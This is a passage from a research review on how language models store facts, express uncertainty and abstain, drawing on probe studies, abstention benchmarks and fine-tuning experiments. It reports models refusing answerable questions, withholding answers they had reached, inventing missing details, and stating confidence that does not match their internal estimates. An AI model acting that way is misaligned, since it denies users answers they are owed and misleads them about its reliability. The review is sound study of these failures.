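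Earlier studies had often trained a probe on one kind of statement and tested it on another, so the probe could have been to blame for a failure. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements. These also did badly, so they concluded that the model's representation of truth had broken down. The decline also appeared when they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in a standard test. However, some of the decline may occur because a statement full of typos is hard for the model to interpret, in which case the model could still store the fact but fail to retrieve it.

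It's unclear what this implies for hidden knowledge, because Haller and colleagues tested judgments of single statements, not rankings of rival answers to a question. Rewording the questions might lower the probe's K in *Inside-Out*, but P(True) declined faster than the probes in their test, so the gap between the probe and P(True) could persist or even widen.

### Features for known and unknown entities

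A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's internal states, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the states and see whether the output changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* to study the opposite failure, in which a model answers a question about something it does not know.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal state into a few components from a large dictionary. These components, called features, often correspond to something a person can name. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

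Some features were active almost only on known entities and others on unknown ones, across all four types. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan", the invented film *20 Angry Men* and a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

Strengthening this "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smallest model decline almost every question about unknown entities, and it also made the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player whom it otherwise declined to discuss. These interventions were large, about twice the normal size of the internal state. Removing a feature is a better test, and when the researchers changed the weights so that the model could no longer represent the "unknown" feature, refusals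 dropped sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, yet they affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning uses a recognition mechanism formed during pretraining.

The same mechanism could also cause a model to withhold facts. Some attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another, retrieve an entity's attributes. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the entity's name, even when the model knew the entity. If the feature activated by mistake, it could trigger a refusal and make the stored fact harder to recall.

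Recognising an entity is different from knowing a particular fact about it. A model may recognise Oasis without having stored where the band first played. The "known" feature would then make the model more likely to answer, even though the answer would be a guess. Ferrando and colleagues therefore caution that their features may not reflect broader self-knowledge.

They also looked for a feature that predicts errors, using only questions that the model tried to answer. The best one in Gemma 2B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, before the model produced the first word. In ordinary text, this feature responds to reports that something is undisclosed or unknown, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The model's internal state therefore predicted many of its errors, but the model answered anyway.

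Looking at more layers does not always help. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that asks a model whether it can answer a question and measures the probability of "yes" at every layer, not just the last. On trivia questions, the combined score for the small model Phi-3-mini had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.649 for the last layer alone.

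### Uncertainty that does not reach the text

An internal signal that a model doesn't know something is useful to readers only if the model puts it into words, and pretraining alone does not seem to teach models to do this. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese. They tested it on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 that combined a real event with a fictional act. In one mixed case, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, which really happened, and then presents the art of flying.

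The model's average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones, so it assigned lower probability to false history than to true history. Yet it used expressions such as "I do not know" in only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. The researchers call this difference only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. In the old texts, officials often declare that "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned this pattern.

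Perplexity comes from output probabilities, so this is not hidden knowledge in the *Inside-Out* sense. It may not be knowledge of history either, because a model will assign higher probability to familiar phrases whether or not it has stored the events. The words for "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", which describe one of the real events, appear 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for a campaign against the Arab Empire, from one of the invented events, never appears. The lack of useful hedging is better supported, since it held for all eight models that the researchers tested in Chinese, English and Japanese. But none had more than 1.6 billion parameters, so larger base models might behave differently.

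### Where stated confidence comes from

A fine-tuned model's stated confidence can barely predict whether its answer is correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions and had it give a percentage confidence in each answer. The model was right 57% of the time but gave close to maximum confidence 98% of the time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554), while a probe on its last layer reached 0.805. A score based on the probabilities of the first token, which requires no probe, reached 0.701. Further training can make the stated confidence reflect some of this information.

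Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where the confidence rating comes from in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence. The model might compute the rating only when asked for one, or it might judge the answer straight away and retrieve that judgement later.

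The evidence favours retrieval. The crucial position is the line break right after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches the request for a rating. When the researchers copied the internal state at this position from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case, the stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. Copying the state from another high-confidence answer did not lower it, which suggests that the state carries a judgement of the answer and not just its content.

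Internal states at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a combination of scores from the answer's output probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses how well the answer fits the question and does not simply report how probable the words were. However, stated confidence was worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

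One of their controls matters for all research with probes because it shows that a probe can find information in a place where the model does not use it. At the token after the line break, probes could still read both the model's confidence and whether the answer was correct, but changing the internal state there had no effect on the rating.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic about what stated confidence reflects. They studied three smaller models, training one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's predictions had a 0.80 correlation with actual accuracy. But the two probes read almost perpendicular directions in the internal states, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and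 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes the related argument that stated confidence acts as a yes-or-no check on whether an output looks plausible.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues had the model rate an answer that was already in the prompt. For the confidence probe, Miao and Ungar asked for a rating without an answer, so the model had nothing specific to assess. The numbers in an internal state are also correlated with one another, so the readings of two perpendicular probes can be correlated too, and perpendicular probes don't prove that two signals are unrelated. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions by comparing average states instead, the similarity rose to 0.26 in one layer. It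 fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. Their method shifts the internal state along the confidence direction until the stated confidence matches the probe's estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven without retraining the model.

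## Tests that question released models

Few commercial models are open to probes, but anyone can ask them questions. Researchers use the replies to estimate how many stored facts a model fails to give, how often it answers without any basis, and whether its wording reflects how unsure it is.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each fact. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

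Two of the ten tasks test encoding, using the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name as the passage. Four are questions without the passage. Two of these ask for the bassist, and two name Paterson and ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded as a user would type it. The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice versions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. Thinking here means text a model generates to work towards an answer before giving it. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds at either task with the passage, and as knowing the fact if it answers all four open questions correctly. Combining the two standards gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

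| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
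| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking cut these shares to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2, a later model, encoded 92% of the facts and directly recalled 57%, both lower than GPT-5. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when choosing training text, so models have probably encoded less of what appears only in obscure sources.

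Recall was weakest for rare facts and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the most visited pages with the fifth from the least visited. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9% of its encoded facts, and both reversed questions for 74%.

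The researchers conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion. But a model can only fail to recall what it has stored, and the small model had stored very little. The share of stored facts that the models could recall directly rose from about 6% to 47%, so size helped recall a great deal in this family.

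### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, and as knowing it if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model passes each task 90% of the time, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% of them (0.9⁴). These figures are close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%, even though the passage makes no difference to the hypothetical model.

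Real results are not independent, because a model that never stored a fact will probably fail every question about it. This makes the artificial gap smaller, but perhaps not by much. If GPT-5's results in the two directions were independent, it would pass all four questions on 61% of its encoded facts (0.829 × 0.74), but it passed them on about 65%. GPT-5 fails to recall 17% of the facts it encodes when judged only on questions in the original direction, and 35% when it must pass all four. Requiring answers in both directions therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall.

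The rules may also exaggerate the contrast between rare and popular facts, making a modest difference in difficulty look like nearly equal storage and very unequal recall. If a model passed each task 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% of the time for rare ones, and the results were independent, it would count as encoding 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, a gap of 1 point. It would count as knowing 85% and 63%, a gap of 22 points.

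Calderon and colleagues ran several robustness tests. When they raised the pass mark from half of the answers to 99%, encoding stayed close to its ceiling in the strongest models, and recall failures became more important. A second grading model agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample of answers. Treating partly correct answers differently hardly changed the profiles, and eight answers per question were enough for stable estimates. These tests all keep the "any" rule for encoding and the "all" rule for knowing. A fairer test would compare the pass rate on the question that follows the passage with the pass rate on the same question without the passage.

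The comparison by direction is safer, because it applies the same rule to both sides. It also holds when the researchers include facts that a model failed to encode. They argue that the weakness lies in recall, because reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form. Nine of the thirteen models even did better on them. They reason that if the models had stored the link in only one direction, they should have done worse on reversed questions in any format.

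However, a model could recognise the right answer to the multiple-choice question about Paterson's band without having stored a link from Paterson to the band. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions former members of Friends Again, which rules that band out. For each of the others, the model can go from the band to its bassist, which is the direction in which the fact appears in Wikipedia.

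The profiles show that strong models often fail to state facts that they can produce in another setting, but how often this happens depends heavily on what counts as knowing. A user who only asks questions such as "Who played bass in Love and Money?" will see a lower failure rate than the headline figures.

### What thinking adds to recall

*Inside-Out* found hidden knowledge by reading internal states. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may only need the right context to generate such facts. This is plausible, but they did not test it on the same facts. A direct test would take correct answers that a probe ranks first but the model never generates in 1,000 attempts, and check whether the model generates them when given a Wikipedia passage.

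Thinking is a kind of context that the model generates for itself. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied its effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Users can switch thinking on or off in these models, so the study compares the two modes using the same weights. The questions came from SimpleQA Verified and from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates.

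The researchers measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If an answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is about 63%. With a large k, pass@k therefore measures whether a model can reach an answer, even if it rarely gives it. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k.

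A model can also score well at a large k by varying its guesses, since naming a different year each time will eventually produce the right one. But thinking also improved accuracy on a single answer, which varied guessing would not do. In WikiProfile, thinking helped the models trained to do it give correct answers more consistently. But the Gemma 3 models, which only followed an instruction to reason step by step, got more questions right at least once and fewer right reliably.

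A question such as who played bass in a band has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified are single-step. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more on the other 10%, although there were too few of those questions for a firm comparison. They then tested two explanations for why thinking helps, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

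One reason reasoning helps is that generating more text gives the network more computation before it must answer. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so length matters, but the benefit on SimpleQA Verified declined once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens. With its own reasoning, the model averaged 27.9% and 56.9%, so meaningless text produced most of the gain on single answers. Over many samples, the filler fell further behind real reasoning.

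The other explanation is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and worked much better than filler of similar length. For example, without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. After seeing the other kings it had listed in its reasoning, it correctly named Birendra.

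A model can also get these related facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model check each one using web search. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could explain much of the gap, because they lead to errors in both the reasoning and the answer. To account for this, the researchers compared the two success rates for each question. A line fitted to these rates had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. But some of the rates were calculated from as few as ten responses, and the resulting noise also flattens a fitted line.

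In a simulation on SimpleQA Verified, keeping only responses whose recalled facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. The simulation relied on web search, so it suggests what better reasoning could achieve but is not a method for a model working from memory.

### Answering when there is no basis for an answer

Even with thinking, a model cannot recall many facts, and it should decline to answer questions about those. *AA-Omniscience* measures this with a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, which means wrong answers to about 22%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got far fewer questions right but made less than half as many errors.

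Some benchmarks use questions that nobody could answer, so any definite answer is unsupported and there is no need to find out what the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Hedging or pointing out the missing information counts as abstaining, which is a broader definition than SimpleQA's.

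The average score of the Llama 3.1 models showed almost no change from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented it.

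Two pairs of models are a small basis for a general claim. Some support comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. Abstention generally improved while the model was trained on example responses and human preferences, then worsened when it was trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers. This fits the argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. However, the model used to identify abstentions matched human labels only 88% of the time, and all the models are now old.

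The effect of giving the same model more time to think is less clear. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 think for longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed level or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. This benchmark therefore doesn't show that thinking itself causes unsupported assertions. The training that produced these models rewarded or imitated definite answers, which may be enough to explain the decline in abstention.

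### Terms and events that do not exist

Unanswerable questions of this kind test whether a model notices a fault in the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge. Questions about invented things come closer to testing whether it notices a gap, because they look like ordinary questions about something obscure. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 62,000 invented names by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include "entermolecule chemistry", based on nuclear chemistry, and a historical event called the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of over 2 trillion tokens.

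Their questions either ask whether the thing exists or assume it does and ask what it means, when it began or where it happened. The hallucination rate is the percentage of replies that do not abstain. The table shows this rate for invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
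| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never claimed that invented terms existed, but it explained the meaning of about a third of them when the question assumed they were real. It evidently had some basis for doubt, since it abstained when asked directly whether a term existed.

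The figures for questions about meaning may be somewhat too high. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could work out what the term would mean if anyone used it. Dates and places are harder to work out from a term, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave definite answers about them much less often. Gemma 3 12B gave definite answers to most of those questions too.

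GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one, contrary to the trend in s1.1. But its reasoning sometimes exceeded the length limit at the higher settings, and Jung and Gonen scored only the replies that reached an answer. If the model was more likely to exceed the limit on confusing questions, the results would overstate how well it did at the medium level. Larger versions of a model did not consistently do better either. Qwen3 generally improved up to 14 billion parameters, then got worse at 32 billion.

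A reply can contain errors even when the model abstains. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had abstained and found false or invented information in 11 of them, usually about something related to the question. For example, a model may say that a battle never took place and then describe a real battle incorrectly.

The models that abstained most on questions about invented things also tended to abstain more on questions about common, real ones. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off by putting answerable and unanswerable questions in the same test. It uses 960 questions from public datasets and adds 240 that have no supported answer because they name invented things, ask about an undocumented connection or omit necessary details. The table gives results for four of the nine open models tested.

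| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.2% | 3.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3% | 5.7% | 92.5% |

Qwen3-8B scored perfectly on the unanswerable questions but declined to answer more than a third of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues call these abstentions unnecessary, but some may be correct, because the model may not know the answer even when one exists. The test would penalise an honest "I don't know" in the same way as a refusal to state a known fact.

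Qwen3.5-9B has the best overall score because it declined nearly all the unanswerable questions and few of the others. But it neither answered correctly nor declined on 46% of the answerable questions, and the Mistral model did the same on 52%. Both models were good at declining questions that had no answer, but they often failed to decline answerable questions when they did not know the answer. A high score on invented names is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise what it does not know.

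Jung and Gonen are more optimistic about what can be learned from invented names. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare real things, and 0.32 with the rate for common ones. This supports using invented names to study rare topics, but a correlation between rates doesn't show that models decline on the particular rare topics they know nothing about.

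Invented questions may also have a recognisable style. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on letter and word patterns, and it ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were strong clues. At its standard cut-off, the classifier found fewer than half of the unanswerable questions, but a language model could use similar clues more effectively. Meng and colleagues therefore treat high abstention as behaviour on their test, not as proof of self-knowledge.

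### Abstention that depends on the answer format

How a question offers the option to abstain can change the result. In Meng and colleagues' test, different instructions changed Llama 3 8B's overall score by up to 16 percentage points. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a smaller change to the prompt. The researchers gave three commercial models logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option.

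The models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems on average, although every problem had a definite answer, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The effect hardly changed when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean". In one response, a model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The choice was also stable, since the models picked "Unknown" in all three repeat runs for 66% of the problems where they had abstained.

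Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the models to solve the problems on which they had abstained. The models got about 66% right. The researchers infer that the models could solve these problems but denied it. With two options, though, guessing gets 50% right. If a model solved some problems and guessed the rest, a score of 66% would mean that it solved only about a third of them. Abstaining would also have been better under an error penalty of 3, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

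Other results suggest that the models' uncertainty was partly real. The models chose "Unknown" more often for problems that needed more steps, and much more often when that was the correct label. But according to a separate classifier, the reasoning had reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of the cases in which the model then chose "Unknown", so in those cases the model withheld an answer it had.

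It's doubtful how far this carries over to factual questions. In these logic problems, "Unknown" can be a claim that the premises don't settle the matter, rather than an admission of ignorance. The premises are also in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall anything. When Ling and colleagues added the option to multiple-choice questions on science and medicine, the models chose it on no more than 2.5% of them. The experiment shows that an abstention rate can depend on the options a test provides, but not that open factual questions have the same problem.

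In tests on the Gemma 4 family, the effect was stronger in small models after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Ling and colleagues suspect that this training teaches models to respond the same way to hard problems as to problems that have no answer. When they asked the three commercial models why they had abstained, the models said in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem was unanswerable, though all the problems had answers.

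### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

A model that hedges can share a doubtful answer without presenting it as certain. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to score this. A response expresses uncertainty faithfully if each claim sounds as certain as the model actually is. The score compares two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how certain the model would seem to a reader, and confidence is how consistently the model supports the claim when it answers the question again:

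faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the response

Suppose a model's answer is "Oasis", without qualification, which gives a decisiveness of 1. When the question is repeated 10 times, 4 of the answers name a different band. The model's confidence is therefore 0.6, and the response scores 0.6. If the original answer is instead "I think it was Oasis, but I'm not sure", and readers take that to mean about 60% certainty, the score is 1. Repeating the question is only one way to estimate confidence, and it has the weaknesses of any test that relies on sampling.

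An average over ordinary questions can be misleading, because a model that is nearly always consistent will score well by never hedging. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore weight every level of confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. However, a model that expressed 50% certainty about everything would score 0.75 without distinguishing between any of its answers.

The score does not depend on whether an answer is true. A model that names the Stone Roses every time and sounds certain is perfectly faithful, even though the answer is wrong. A calibration measure would count this as an error, so a model can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

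In *Know2Guess*, Meng and colleagues measured calibration by asking each model to state a percentage confidence with its answer. The six models outside the older FLAN-T5 family had expected calibration errors between 0.42 and 0.57. Qwen3.5-9B had an error of 0.48 and was right on about half of the questions it answered. A model with that accuracy that always claimed 98% confidence would have about the same error. The models tested are small open models. Because they were asked for a number, the results do not show how they would hedge in ordinary sentences.

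In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they scored the reasoning text along with the final answers than when they scored the final answers alone. The models had written down doubts in their reasoning and then left them out of their final answers. Reasoning text is an imperfect record of how a model reaches an answer, and s1.1 learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work whether or not it had a reason to. But whether or not the written doubts reflect real uncertainty, a user who sees only the final answer gets no warning of them.

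Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) describing when not to give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often on unanswerable questions, with no significant rise in mistaken abstentions. The models could therefore recognise more of these questions than their usual answers suggested.

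## Fine-tuning experiments: how training separates statements from knowledge

A system prompt can make models decline more unanswerable questions, so models may answer these questions because of their training, not because they can't tell them from answerable ones. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning models on different examples, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the answers.

### Schulman's hypothesis

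In a lecture at UC Berkeley on 19 April 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, compared the facts a network stores in pretraining to a knowledge graph. He described fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into answers. Berkeley News released the lecture as the podcast *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

One of his examples, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, is a training question about the genre of *Star Wars*. If the network has already stored "sci-fi", the example teaches it to give correct answers. Another question asks for the name of the film about Han Solo. If the network never stored the answer, *Solo*, the example teaches it to give a title when it doesn't know one, even though the title in the training set is correct.

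Schulman warned that the wrong training answers can also teach a network to withhold information, such as when an example answers "I don't know" to a question the network could have answered. The people who write training examples can't reliably avoid teaching a network to withhold information or to hallucinate, because they don't know what it has stored. Schulman expected more hallucination when a small model learns from ChatGPT's output, since the larger model has stored facts that the smaller one lacks.

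Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. If a model learns to imitate people who have information it lacks, it imitates them best by guessing that information and then acting as confidently as someone who had it.

Schulman thought that imitation could teach a model how to express doubt but not when to do so. He proposed reinforcement learning for that.

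### Learning facts that the model did not have

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects a model's existing knowledge. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions from EntityQuestions. They asked the base model each question under ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They then sorted the questions into four categories based on the results.

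| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
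| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size in which the share of Unknown questions ranged from none to all. Every training example gave the correct answer. The test questions were different from the training questions, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

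The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the training examples were known and half unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0% after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell to 38.8% by the fiftieth pass, as the model learned the rest.

A mixture with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could explain a lower score. To check, the researchers deleted the unknown examples without replacing them. At the best stopping point this made almost no difference, but after 50 passes the models trained without them did better. The harm therefore came from learning the unknown facts. Across all the runs, accuracy was about 0.8 points lower for each tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned unknown facts, and about 0.7 points higher for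 each tenth that consisted of learned known facts.

The model lost some facts it had known very well. A model trained only on Unknown questions got 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions right at its best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

Training only on the best-known facts gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalled unreliably. The difference came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 60.1% after training on the best-known facts and 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts. Training on unreliably recalled facts apparently helped the model recall others of the same kind, so the choice of examples also affects how much of its knowledge a model fails to express.

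### Forgetting or learning to guess

Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on these questions too, but by less than half as much. For example, learning where an obscure town is could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without a basis, as Schulman had suggested.

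Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different cause. They first reproduced the effect in three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, answering the objection that the original study used only one model. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

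The researchers then taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of the new facts in both cases, but training on a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for a million random labels. With 10,000 places, the researchers also tested versions in which random characters replaced one or two pieces of each invented name. Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with intact names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two replaced, and 2.1 with random labels. The drop was larger for names that were more similar to real cities in the base model's internal states.

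Kaplan and colleagues infer that the new facts interfere with similar old ones. Because the model represents Bergadena much like Milan, an update that links Bergadena to Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there. They argue that if practice at answering without knowledge were the cause, both kinds of name should have done the same damage.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the behavioural account, in which the habit of guessing spreads to every question. But a model could also learn to guess about unfamiliar names that look like places, while treating random labels as a separate kind of input. A second experiment is harder to reconcile with guessing, because the model learned to imitate thousands of answers it did not know and still kept nearly everything it had. The researchers penalised the model whenever its output probabilities moved away from those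 of an earlier copy. It learned the unknown facts almost as well as before, but lost only about 2 points on the old ones instead of 15.

The same remedy worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses from the Alpaca dataset, though standard training did less damage there. It left factual accuracy only 2.6 points below its starting level, but 7.4 points below the best level of any run.

Neither study settles whether Schulman was right about unsupported assertions. Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination only when a model gets wrong something it previously got right, but Schulman's claim is about questions the model could never answer. In the main experiments of both studies, every training example contains an answer, so even a model trained only on known facts gets no examples of declining to answer.

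### The answers attached to unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the claim more directly by changing the responses a model is trained to give when it lacks the answer. They sampled 12 answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 7B and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained three versions of the model on the same questions.

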